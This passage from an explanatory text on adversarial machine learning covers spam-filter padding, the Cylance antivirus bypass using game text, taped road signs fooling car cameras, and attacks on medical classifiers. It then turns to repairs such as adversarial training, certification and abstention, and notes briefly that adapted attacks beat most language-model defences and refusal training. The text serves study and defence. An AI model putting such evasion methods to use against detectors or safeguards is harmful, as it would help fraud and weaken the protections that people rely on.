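| What the spammer does | Words needed, naive Bayes | Test messages | Words needed, maximum entropy | Test messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses from public text | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| Tests words and uses the first that work | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
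| Tests words and uses the strongest | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

The spam filters had learned to treat words common in legitimate mail as evidence that a message is legitimate. A spammer creates an exception to this rule by adding those words to an advertisement, which does not make the advertisement less effective.

The best guesses were words much more common in news articles or online discussions than in spam. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, because so many spammers had already used them. A spammer using the most common English words would have needed roughly 850 to 2,100 of them. Wittel and Wu needed only 100 against SpamBayes, but they had removed the spam-like words from their list and were padding a single short message.

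The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes on ordinary mail, at the same rate of false alarms. But it was much easier to beat once the spammer could test words. Its most useful word for a spammer had a weight of −0.63, compared with −0.13 for naive Bayes. Anyone who chose between the filters by test error would have picked the one more vulnerable to this attack.

Testing a filter is worthwhile for a spammer only if it gets enough mail through. Lowd and Meek thought 100,000 test messages reasonable for a spammer who wants to deliver 10 million, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

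The study found frequent retraining to be the only effective remedy. When spammers could pad their messages with words from a list of 1,000 found by testing, the naive Bayes filter blocked 63% to 87% less spam and the maximum entropy filter over 99% less. After retraining on mail that included the padded spam, both filters blocked about as much as they had before the attack. But the spammers in this test kept using the same list, and real ones could look for new words. Retraining can also make a filter more likely to block legitimate mail. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) discusses an experiment in which this happened to a filter poisoned by spammers' messages.

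### A malware classifier biased towards a game

In 2019 the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber found that text from a computer game could hide malicious programs from CylancePROTECT, a commercial antivirus product. The product used a neural network to score program files from −1,000 (most malicious) to +1,000 (most benign). According to Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019), the network used 7,000 features of each file, many of which depended only on whether the file contained certain text.

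Cylance's product also had a list of exceptions that overrode the network's score when a file closely resembled one of a few dozen known families of programs. One of these families was a popular online game. Making malware resemble the game closely enough to qualify would have been very hard, because thousands of features had to match. But Skylight's researchers suspected that Cylance had retrained the network after it wrongly flagged the game, and that the network now treated the game's text as strong evidence of a harmless file. This history was a guess, although SC Media also traced the bias to Cylance's decision to exempt the game.

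The learned rule was right in ordinary use, because a program that contains the game's text is almost certainly the game. But an attacker can copy that text into any other program without breaking it. Adding the text raised one hacking tool's score from −852 to +999. Skylight tested 384 malicious files, and 88.5% passed as benign. Cylance found a 50% success rate in its own tests and disputed Skylight's description of the trick as a universal bypass.

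Finding the bias took skilled work on an installed copy of the product. But CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to software flaws, publicly warned in *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) that even unsophisticated attackers could then use the bias to disguise any program they had.

Cylance distributed a patch on 21 July 2019, three days after Skylight Cyber announced the flaw. The patch added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when a few features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. CERT/CC expected the patch to stop this particular text, but thought attackers could almost certainly find something similar using the remaining features. That September, Skylight reported that the trick still worked on the home edition, but said it had been unable to check the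 business edition.

### Altered road signs

Someone who alters a road sign cannot set individual pixels, and the alteration has to work as the distance and light change. McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes a very simple alteration that worked. The security company's researchers first made stickers that fooled their own image classifier, and similar stickers also fooled the Mobileye camera in two 2016 Teslas. They then used fewer and fewer stickers, until only a two-inch strip of black tape was left. The tape lengthened the middle bar of the 3 on a 35 mph sign, and the camera read the sign as 85.

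One of the cars could set its cruise control from the signs it read, and it began to accelerate towards 85 before the driver braked. This happened only when the driver switched on cruise control in a particular way. Many people who looked at the sign did not notice the alteration.

Nobody outside Mobileye knows what rule the camera had learned, but it may have used a long middle bar as one cue for telling an 8 from a 3. The sign still meant 35, so the error came from how the rule was fitted to its training data rather than from a real exception to the rule.

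McAfee reported its findings to both companies in the autumn of 2019, and neither announced plans to change the cameras already on the road. Mobileye said that newer versions handled such signs correctly. In very limited testing, McAfee did not fool a 2020 camera.

Later tests on a wider range of cars gave mixed results. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four 2023 and 2024 cars from best-selling brands in the United States. They reproduced three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign from a camera, and designed the stickers using two public models. They tried each of 30 combinations of attack, model, car and sign three times. Two combinations succeeded every time, both against the same car's recognition of stop signs, and the other 28 never did. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with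 an average of 51.6% in the original papers for attacks transferred between research models.

One likely reason is that three of the four cars store the signs they detect. After detecting a sign for one second, they kept it in memory even when the researchers had hidden it for a minute, and deleted it only after driving past the spot. Stickers meant to hide a sign from such a car must therefore work at every moment when the camera could recognise it, while an attack that creates a false sign has to work only once. Suppose an attack has a 50% chance of fooling the camera at each of five independent moments. It would hide a real sign with probability 0.5⁵, or about 3%, and create a false one with probability 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%.

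Sign memory cannot fully explain why the attacks failed, because they all failed on the one car without it, and the car they fooled had it. The stickers may have transferred poorly from the public models to the cars. The tests may also understate the risk in traffic, because the cars approached at 5 mph. At that speed a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, five times as long as at 25 mph, so the camera had more chances to recognise the sign.

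A more recent result is consistent with the advantage of false signs. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a 97% success rate in getting commercial cars to display a speed limit or a children-crossing warning in response to a fake sign. Each car made only ten passes in each scenario, on a sunny afternoon.

A fake sign costs little to print, but it is hard to see who would profit from one. Fortune (2020) reported that McAfee did not consider its finding a serious risk to motorists. A vandal could instead put up a genuine 85 mph sign, which would fool people as well as cameras.

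### Medical images and billing codes

In medicine, the people who supply the inputs may also be paid according to the output. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018) that this makes American healthcare an especially likely target. A hospital sends an insurer codes for a patient's diagnoses and treatments, and the codes determine the payment. Some providers already "upcode", choosing codes that pay more than the case justifies, and insurers respond by demanding particular tests as proof. Finlayson and colleagues expect that insurers will eventually also require an algorithm to confirm some diagnoses from images. The payment would then depend on an image supplied by the hospital seeking it.

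To test whether such an attack could work, they built three classifiers modelled on the best medical systems of the time. These detected diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, and melanoma in pictures of skin. They attacked all three with projected gradient descent, with and without full access to the model, and reported high success rates both ways. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025) cites later work in which medical images proved considerably easier to attack than ordinary photographs.

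An insurer could catch a dishonest clinic that sends another patient's scan. Retinas, X-rays and skin photographs are often as distinctive as fingerprints, so the insurer could check whether a picture matches the patient's earlier ones or has appeared in another claim. A slightly altered scan of the right patient would pass both checks. If the attacker chooses a borderline case, even an expert reviewer may not be able to say that the algorithm was wrong, since specialists often disagree about such cases.

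Several other conditions would help an attacker. Clinics take medical images with standard positioning and exposure, so the alteration does not have to survive changes of angle and light as it would on a road sign. Most successful medical classifiers in 2018 were adapted from the same few public networks, which makes an attack on one more likely to work on another. Flaws would also last, because hospitals update their software slowly. In 2013, most American hospitals were still using an edition of the diagnostic codes published in 1978.

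The fraud described so far is hypothetical. Finlayson and colleagues attacked their own classifiers, so no vendor had a flaw to fix, and they do not report a case of anyone altering an image to get paid. Upcoding in medical billing, however, already happens. A provider can look for a combination of codes that are each true but together bring an unusually high payment. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that this is arguably already an adversarial attack on payment algorithms. The provider needs no gradient and learns from each claim which combinations pay. But the payment rule may have been written by hand, in which case its errors did not come from a finite sample.

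### Applicants who pay to change their features

A provider who upcodes is responding to a known rule at a known cost. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this situation as a game. Its opening example is a school that wants to predict which applicants will do well. The number of books in the parents' home is a good predictor, but parents who learn that the school counts books can buy many and never read them.

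In the game, a decision-maker such as a lender first publishes a rule *f*, which gives +1 to applicants it accepts and −1 to those it rejects. An applicant with features *x* can then change them to Δ(*x*) at a cost of *c*(*x*, Δ(*x*)). The right decision *h*(*x*) depends on the applicant's original features. The two sides try to maximise:

lender: P[*h*(*x*) = *f*(Δ(*x*))]

applicant: mean[*f*(Δ(*x*)) − *c*(*x*, Δ(*x*))]

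Acceptance raises an applicant's payoff from −1 to +1. A rejected applicant will therefore change their features if some change that secures acceptance subtracts less than 2 from the payoff. Unlike a spammer and a spam filter, an applicant and a decision-maker can both gain, for example when a lender accepts someone who will repay.

Suppose the lender uses a credit score, and applicants will repay if and only if their original score is at least 60. A loan is worth $200 to each applicant, so 200 replaces the 2 in the formula. Raising the score by one point costs the applicant $20 and doesn't affect whether they will repay.

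| Original score | Will repay? | Cost to reach 60 | Result with a threshold of 60 | Cost to reach 70 | Result with a threshold of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | No | $300 | Rejected | $500 | Rejected |
| 52 | No | $160 | Pays and is accepted | $360 | Rejected |
| 58 | No | $40 | Pays and is accepted | $240 | Rejected |
| 63 | Yes | $0 | Accepted | $140 | Pays and is accepted |
| 75 | Yes | $0 | Accepted | $0 | Accepted |

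With a threshold of 60, everyone who starts above 50 gets a loan, and the lender is wrong about two of the five applicants. A lender who anticipates this can set the threshold at 70. Only applicants who start above 60 will then find it worthwhile to raise their scores to the threshold, so the lender is right about all five. But the applicant with 63 now has to spend $140 to raise a score that was already good enough, and the lender's payoff does not include this cost.

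The higher threshold works because all applicants pay the same price per point. If the applicant with a score of 52 paid $10 a point, reaching 70 would cost $180 and be worthwhile. If the applicant with 63 paid $30 a point, reaching 70 would cost $210 and would not be worthwhile. No threshold would then sort these two correctly, because any that kept out the applicant with 52 would also keep out the applicant with 63.

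Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to learn a nearly optimal rule when costs are separable, meaning that they take the form:

*c*(*x*, *y*) = max{0, *c*₂(*y*) − *c*₁(*x*)}

For the books, *c*₂(*y*) is the price of the collection the applicant wants to show and *c*₁(*x*) is the value of the books already in the house. All applicants who need to change will aim for the cheapest collection that the school accepts. Whether they reach it depends only on *c*₁(*x*), so whatever rule the school publishes, it ends up accepting everyone above some value of *c*₁. The school therefore only has to choose that value, and a modest sample is enough to choose it well, however complicated the true pattern is. But "nearly optimal" here means close to the best that any published rule can achieve, and even the best rule will be poor if *c*₁ is a weak predictor of who will do well.

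Other kinds of cost make the problem much harder. Hardt and colleagues proved that, in general, no efficient algorithm can get reasonably close to the best rule unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that even finding a rule that no small adjustment would improve is intractable in the worst case, under a similar assumption. These results do not rule out good solutions for particular lenders.

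Hardt and colleagues also tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They estimated how much a spammer would lose by changing each feature, such as by removing the link a review was written to promote. Their classifier was more accurate than a standard one even when spammers gamed the system only slightly and the estimates were considerably wrong.

Many lenders keep their scoring rules secret to prevent gaming. Hardt and colleagues do not consider this a robust solution, since details can leak and applicants can learn from who gets accepted. Regulation also sometimes requires openness.

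The model treats every change of features as gaming, because *h* depends on the original features. This is right for books that go unread, but if the child reads them and does better at school as a result, the right decision may change too. Likewise, one applicant might raise a credit score by moving a debt to an account that the score ignores, and another by paying the debt off. Both could gain the same number of points, but only the second has become more likely to repay, and the lender cannot tell from the score alone which applicant that is.

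Suppose the applicant with a score of 52 pays off debts, reaches 60 and will now repay. A threshold of 60 correctly accepts this applicant, but the threshold of 70 that kept out gaming wrongly rejects them. A lender can reduce this conflict by using features that are hard to change without also changing the applicant's ability to repay. By this standard, the number of books in a house is a poor feature, and a reading test would be better.

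### How common such attacks are

Warnings about adversarial examples have often described more harm than recorded attacks have caused. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* presented McAfee's tape experiment as evidence that such methods could wreck autonomous driving systems. Finlayson and colleagues cited billions of dollars in healthcare payments in their warning.

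In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues looked for real cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI, and found none that involved gradients or stemmed from adversarial examples. The database now includes Skylight's report on Cylance, but that was a demonstration by researchers who did not use gradients.

Apruzzese and colleagues also obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing pages, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 pages, most of them unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined 100 of the others, and *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) lists the tricks they found. In 25 pages the imitated company's name appeared in a different style, in 16 it was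 missing, in 11 the logo was stretched, and in 6 the words "log in" were disguised. The pages' creators may not have meant these changes to fool a detector.

The sample contains only pages about which the detector was unsure, but a calculated attack can make a model confidently wrong. The detector would have passed such a page as harmless, and the analysts would never have seen it. Incident databases can also miss attacks, because they depend on someone noticing and reporting them. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet prove the claim in their title.

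The effort and expense of attacks give a better reason to believe that calculated attacks are rare. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. Both relied only on what they knew about phishing. People who make phishing pages for a living already have such knowledge, but research papers seldom take it into account. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave a cost in money.

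Deployed systems also contain more than a model. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as a series of layers. The first layers block large numbers of similar attempts, and few messages reach the deep-learning model at the end. The system also does not respond immediately. An attacker who sends thousands of test messages would probably be blocked before learning much about the model.

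*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reaches a similar view after reviewing supposedly real-world attacks, most of them from a catalogue kept by MITRE, an American research organisation. Some would not have given a real attacker what they wanted, even if they had succeeded. In others, academics showed that an attack was possible, but it was unclear who would want to carry it out.

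There is little evidence from 2025 and 2026, and some of it repeats the earlier finding. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) says there is no concrete evidence that a real intruder has used gradients to evade a network intrusion detector, but it cites Apruzzese for this rather than a new survey. It considers simple changes made without knowledge of the model more practical. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) used gradients in its attack but acknowledges that a real attacker might instead make random changes and keep whichever worked best.

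Attackers commonly evade detection. Help Net Security's *PhishLumos* describes a system that finds phishing campaigns that hide their content from automated scanners. Starting from 600 difficult web addresses, the system found 192,407 more in six months, and at least one security scanner later flagged 92% of those as malicious. A scanner that sees only a harmless page may classify it correctly, so these attackers do not need an error in the learned rule. When hiding the page is this easy, they have little reason to search for errors in the model.

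## Repairing the rule and what it costs

Retraining a spam filter or patching an antivirus product removes errors that someone has already found. A more ambitious repair would make the model correct on every input within a stated distance of an ordinary one, so that a new search within that distance would find no errors.

### How many examples a robust rule needs

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that robust accuracy can take many more training examples than ordinary accuracy. In their first model, each input is a list of *m* numbers. The average input is θ for one class and −θ for the other, and a typical entry of θ is about 1 or −1. Each input is its class average plus independent normal noise in every entry. A classifier can still be accurate when the noise is several times larger than the entries of θ, because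 it adds up evidence from all *m* entries.

One training example is enough for an ordinary error of 1%. If an attacker may change every entry by up to ε, for a fixed ε of at most ¼, the requirement changes to:

enough for a robust error of 1%: *n* ≥ *c* × ε² × √*m*

too few for any algorithm: *n* ≤ *c′* × ε² × √*m* / log *m*

With too few examples, the expected error under attack is about one half, which a classifier could match by always giving the same answer. A CIFAR-10 image has *m* = 3,072 values, so √*m* is about 55 and √*m* / log *m* is about 7. The theorem does not specify the constants *c* and *c′*, so it gives the rate at which the number of examples grows with *m*, but not the number itself.

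In a calculated example, each data point has 3,072 entries with averages of 1 or −1 and noise with a standard deviation of 4.8. A linear classifier that uses its single training example as its weights gets about 1% of new cases wrong. If an attacker can change each entry by 0.25, about a twentieth of the noise's standard deviation, the classifier gets about 48% wrong. Its weights are mostly noise, and the attacker can shift every entry against its weight at once. Using the average of five examples as the weights reduces the error under attack to below 1%.

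The proof shows why a better algorithm would not help much. A learner can only estimate θ from the sample, and with few examples every entry of the estimate is small. An attacker can therefore subtract the estimate from inputs of one class and add it to inputs of the other without exceeding ε. The two classes then look the same to anyone who knows only the sample. The same alteration works on many inputs and against every learner with that sample, so it transfers. The task has no exceptions, and the damage comes entirely from having too little data.

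In Schmidt's second model, every entry is 1 or −1 and matches its class's pattern slightly more than half the time. One example is again enough for ordinary accuracy, and linear classifiers again need many more to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds every entry to 1 or −1 undoes any change smaller than 1, so it also needs only one example to be robust.

Handwritten digits are nearly black and white, and on MNIST, rounding each pixel to black or white greatly reduced the number of examples that networks needed to learn a robust rule. Rounding made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, where intermediate colours carry information. The amount of data needed for a robust rule therefore depends on the task and the model's design, even when ordinary accuracy is equally easy to reach.

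### Four possible obstacles

*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) lists four reasons why known algorithms might fail to produce robust classifiers. A robust classifier may not exist, finding one may take too much data, it may take too much computation, or researchers may not yet have found the right algorithm.

People recognise most altered pictures, which is evidence against the first reason. Against the second, Bubeck and colleagues prove that if a robust rule exists among a known set of candidates, the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates:

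*n* ≈ constant × (δ + δ′) / δ′² × log(number of candidates)

Here δ is the robust error of the best candidate and δ′ is the extra error that the developer will accept. With 2³⁰⁷² candidates and both errors at 1%, the requirement is about 430,000 examples times the constant. Schmidt's result is consistent with this, since a requirement that grows with √*m* is still modest by comparison.

The proof compares every candidate with the sample, which is impractical with 2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁹²⁵, candidates. Bubeck and colleagues showed that computation can be an obstacle by constructing a task that a simple linear classifier learns easily when robustness is not required. A robust rule also exists, and a modest sample contains enough information to identify it. But an algorithm that learns only from averages over the data, as gradient descent in effect does, would need a number of queries that grows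 exponentially with the dimension. The construction hides two well-separated groups in a few random directions and matches many of their averages to those of plain noise, so the usual statistics are almost no help in finding them.

Nobody has shown that classifying photographs or payments resembles this task. But the task does establish that too little data and too little computing power are separate obstacles, and that removing one may leave the other.

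### Training on attacked inputs

The standard attempt at repair is adversarial training, which looks for the weights θ that solve:

minimise over θ: mean[highest value of L(θ, *x* + δ, *y*)], with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε

Training now includes the attacker's search by projected gradient descent. For each batch of training images, the algorithm attacks the current network, keeps the altered images with their correct labels, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on them. It then repeats the attack, because the earlier alterations were made for the old weights. With the usual ten attack steps, training takes about nine times as much computation.

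On MNIST, Schmidt and colleagues trained a network that classified around 90% of test images correctly under attack, not much lower than its rate on training images. On CIFAR-10, their network withstood attacks on practically all its training images but only 47% of test images, although it classified about 87% of unaltered test images correctly. The network could therefore learn a rule that was robust around 50,000 training photographs, but that robustness often did not carry over to new ones.

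Training on extra data narrowed the gap. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests image classifiers with AutoAttack, listed two networks of the same design from October 2020. The one trained with extra data had a robust accuracy of 65.9%, compared with 57.1% for the one trained without it and zero for an ordinary network on the same list.

Adversarial training can even do harm if examples are scarce. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, studied attacks that hide part of the evidence for the right answer, such as a black square over part of a picture. In their mathematical model, one input value determines the class and all the others are noise. The two classes lie at a distance of *r*/2 on either side of the boundary, and there are fewer examples than input values. After training against changes of size ε, the robust error is:

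Φ(−(*r*/2 − ε) / φ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and φ depends on the sample and the attack used in the test but not on ε, so the error rises whenever ε increases. If *r*/2 is 6 and φ is 3, the robust error is 2.3% with ordinary training and 31% with training against changes of 4.5.

Attacked training examples lie closer to the boundary in the one informative direction, so the fitted rule relies less on that direction and more on noise that happens to separate the few examples it has. Clarysse and colleagues found that adversarial training also hurt on small subsets of CIFAR-10 with 2 × 2 masks, but helped with larger samples. Their result concerns visible changes that remove evidence, not the faint changes that RobustBench tests. It could matter for a rare disease or a new type of fraud, where a developer may have only a few dozen examples.

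### What more data and computing power can buy

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how far scale alone can take adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They used image generators to produce up to 100 million artificial training pictures at several levels of quality, and trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on them. The loss, which combined performance on ordinary and attacked images, followed a formula like those for language models:

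loss = A / *N*^α + B / *D*^β + E

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training images, and *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. Lower-quality artificial images raised both *B* and *E*, so adding more of them could not fully make up for their poor quality. With good images, the best use of a larger budget was to increase *N* and *D* at about the same rate.

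Earlier researchers used networks that were too large for their data. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third the size of the previous record holder on the same computing budget, and its robust accuracy was about one percentage point higher. With a larger budget, they reached 73.7% robust accuracy and 93.7% accuracy on unaltered images.

The same formulas predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with perfect artificial pictures. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024. The study's best network used a little over 10²¹ operations. An extrapolation over almost nine orders of magnitude could easily be wrong by a large factor, but scale alone would be impractical even if the estimate were considerably too high.

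Part of the predicted ceiling may come from the test itself. Three members of the team classified the 2,629 attacked pictures that had fooled the network. They were about 25 points less accurate on average than on the unaltered originals. Assuming they would have classified all the other pictures correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling.

Using these answers and GPT-4's, the team judged 727 of the pictures invalid because the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or turned it into something else. A network that labels an altered horse a deer has made no real error if the picture now looks like a deer.

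Removing the invalid pictures raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.5% and the estimate for people to 96.5%. The gap stays at about 17 points, so bad test pictures explain why nobody can reach 100%, but not why networks do worse than people. The comparison probably overstates people's advantage somewhat, because the attack was designed against the network, not people. The estimate for people also comes from a very small sample of three researchers.

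Progress since then has been slow. The network from 2024 still ranked first in an April 2026 copy of RobustBench and in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). The runner-up is the same network with an extra processing step. Its robust accuracy was 75.3% under AutoAttack, but an attack that used a smooth approximation of the extra step lowered this to 73.1%, below that of the unmodified network. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, the leader dates from 2023 and has a robust accuracy of only 42.7%.

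### The loss on ordinary inputs

These networks are more robust, but they make more mistakes on ordinary cases than comparable ordinary networks do. Papers on robust networks usually report accuracy on unaltered images without giving the ordinary network's accuracy, so readers cannot see the loss in accuracy. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, calculated it for 186 networks on RobustBench.

The last column of the table compares each network with an ordinary network of the same design, where Bunzel could find one. The attacker may change each value by up to 8 brightness steps on the two CIFAR tests marked "per value" and by up to 4 on ImageNet. In the remaining test, the total distance is limited to 0.5.

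| Test | Networks | Mean accuracy, unaltered images | Mean robust accuracy | Mean loss against the same design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, per value | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, total distance | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, per value | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, per value | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures is larger when robust networks are compared with the best ordinary networks, which often have newer designs. On CIFAR-10, the best ordinary network is right 99.5% of the time and RobustBench's leader 93.7%, so the leader makes about 12 times as many mistakes. It makes about one and a half times as many as an ordinary network of a similar design, which is right about 96% of the time. Part of the loss probably comes from giving up the useful but fragile cues that Ilyas and his colleagues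 identified.

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose that an ordinary network gets every attacked picture wrong, as on RobustBench, and that all mistakes are equally harmful. The leader then makes fewer mistakes than an ordinary network of similar design only if attackers supply more than about 3% of the pictures, and fewer than the best ordinary network only if they supply more than about 7%. If a mistake on an attacked picture is ten times as harmful, these thresholds fall to about 0.3% and 0.8%. The share of attacked inputs would easily exceed them for a spam filter, but might not for a hospital that has never seen an altered scan, where patients would bear the extra mistakes on ordinary scans.

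Combining networks can reduce the loss of accuracy. MixedNUTS, which mixes the answers of a robust classifier and an ordinary one, came closest to the best ordinary network on the main CIFAR-10 test, trailing it by 4.3 points.

### Collecting the missing cases

Adversarial training covers small changes to the examples a developer already has. It does little for real exceptions that are missing from the sample, such as a species of bird that nobody photographed. The direct remedy for these is to find examples of them.

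In the main example of Feldman's model, a developer sampling at random would need 450,000 more cases to bring the lowest possible error down to 2%. If the developer could instead request one correctly labelled example from each missing subpopulation, about 37,000 more would be enough for the best learner to make no errors.

Developers don't have a list of the cases missing from their training data. They learn about gaps from failures, specialists or searches like those that produced ImageNet-A, and each method finds some kinds of gap more readily than others. For example, training KataGo on positions from a known attack did not protect it from new versions of that attack.

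Added cases can also distort the rule. Suppose Duin's committee passes one in ten students who have excellent marks and a single 2, for reasons that the marks do not show. If a developer searches the archives for students like the one who passed and adds only their records, the model will learn to pass all ten. The developer also has to add the records of those who failed, and even then the best rule based on marks alone will fail all ten and be wrong about one. The small model that Yang and colleagues trained on shortcut images similarly performed worse overall.

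Nor does a larger collection of valid cases fill the space between them, as Kindermans and Staats found even with 66 million drawings.

### Guarantees for a stated change

A certified defence proves that no change to an input within a set limit can alter the model's answer. It therefore gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, which a failed attack cannot provide.

For a linear classifier, the proof is arithmetic. In the earlier fraud-screen example, the fraudster could lower a payment's score by at most 0.8, so any payment that scores above 0.8 will stay flagged. The example payment scored only 0.5, so it had no such guarantee. The bank could extend the guarantee to every payment that scores above 0 by lowering its threshold from 0 to −0.8, but it would then also flag every legitimate payment that scores between −0.8 and 0.

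Neural networks have no such simple limit, but randomized smoothing can provide one for any classifier. Instead of classifying an image once, the system adds random noise to many copies and takes the majority answer. If the network gives the right answer on a share *p* of all possible noisy copies, and *p* is more than one half, the majority cannot change until the attacker has moved the image by at least:

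*r* = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

This is the formula for the distance to a flat boundary, with *p* in place of the error rate. Moving the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. The share of misclassified copies grows most when the errors lie beyond a flat boundary directly ahead, and even then they cannot become the majority before the image has moved by *r*. Because this is the worst case, the guarantee holds without any knowledge of the network's real boundary.

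Extending the guarantee to useful distances lowers the network's accuracy. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who may change every value by 8 brightness steps can move an image a distance of 1.74. With *p* at 99%, withstanding every such move requires noise with σ = 0.75, three-quarters of the range from black to white. A network will misclassify many small photographs with that much noise added.

The system also has to estimate *p* by sampling. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, *p* is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a guaranteed distance of 2.46σ. Getting the same answer from 10,000 copies would raise this only to 3.20σ and take ten times as much computation per decision.

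A certificate covers only the kind of change it specifies, so a proof about faint changes to every pixel does not cover a strip of tape on a road sign or an unusual pose. The certificate guarantees that the answer will stay the same under the specified change, but that answer may be wrong. A model that wrongly fails Duin's brilliant student could be certified to fail every student with nearly the same marks. Certification can rule out some errors that come from fitting the sample, but it cannot provide the correct label for an exception missing from the sample.

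### Declining to answer

Duin recommended passing unusual cases to a person. In Feldman's example, a learner that recognised every unfamiliar subpopulation could decline the 17% of cases that come from them and answer the rest correctly. If an attacker submitted a rare case, the learner would refer it to a person instead of giving a wrong answer.

The fraud screen can combine this with its certificate. It could pass payments that score below −0.8, block those above 0.8, and send the rest to an employee. A fraudster can lower a score by at most 0.8, so no payment that originally scored above zero can pass automatically. The altered payment from the earlier example, which scores −0.3, goes to the employee. The same approach works for any model with a certificate. If the system answers only when no permitted change to the input it receives could alter the answer, an attacker can cause a refusal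 but not a different answer.

The repaired rule decides fewer payments on its own. The bank must pay someone to examine every payment that scores between −0.8 and 0.8, including legitimate ones that nobody has altered. An attacker can also flood that employee with borderline payments, which can delay real customers or tire the employee into approving too much. The rule still automatically approves a fraudulent payment that scored −2 before any alteration.

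Many systems refuse when the model's confidence is low, but this provides no such guarantee. KataGo, for example, still predicted a win with high confidence when it was about to lose its ring of stones.

Adversarial training makes networks less confident even when they are right. Salvatore and colleagues report that ordinary networks are often at least 95% confident on CIFAR-10 photographs, while robust networks are about 60% to 70% confident even on those they classify correctly. A developer who kept a 90% confidence threshold after switching to a robust network would therefore reject a large share of its correct answers. Developers have to reset the threshold for each model, using attacked inputs as well as ordinary ones.

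### Language models

Text has no obvious equivalent of a limit of eight brightness steps per pixel. A paraphrase can change every word of a sentence and keep its meaning, while adding "not" can reverse it. Developers therefore cannot easily specify which changes a language model should withstand, as both adversarial training and certificates require.

There are also far too many possible inputs to cover with examples. Salvatore and colleagues think it likely that, for any given word, exponentially many meaningless sequences would lead a language model to confidently predict that word next. They cite a 2024 experiment by Yamamura and Ganguli that used such sequences to attack language models.

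More recent tests suggest that developers have not closed these gaps. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), for example, attacks adapted to each defence got past most of the defences tested. Training models to refuse harmful requests has a similar weakness, since it can fail on requests unlike those in the training data.

It is harder to say whether attackers or defenders gain more from additional computing power. In Go, resisting known attacks took less computing power than finding them, but finding a new attack took much less than the whole defence.

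Reward models allow a more exact comparison of costs. Under the formula that Aouad and colleagues derived, the number of answers worth choosing from grows roughly in step with the number of human comparisons. Each extra answer costs almost nothing to generate, but a developer who relies on human judgement has to pay a person for each new comparison.

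## What test results can support in high-stakes use

Some errors will remain however much a developer repairs a model, and somebody has to decide whether it is good enough to rely on. The usual evidence is a test on cases the model has not seen. It is easy to read too much into the best possible result, which is no errors.

### No errors in *n* trials

Let μ be the share of ordinary cases that a model gets wrong. If a tester draws *n* cases independently and at random, the model gets all of them right with probability (1 − μ)ⁿ. After a clean test, the tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, any μ that would have made this result less than 5% likely. The largest μ that remains satisfies:

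(1 − μ)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − μ) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small μ, ln(1 − μ) is almost exactly −μ, so:

μ ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, if a classifier makes no errors on n independent random test points, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 3/n. The network that told concentric spheres apart made no errors on 20 million random points, so at that confidence its error rate was below 3/20,000,000, or 1.5 in 10 million. For 99.9% confidence, the 3 becomes 6.9.

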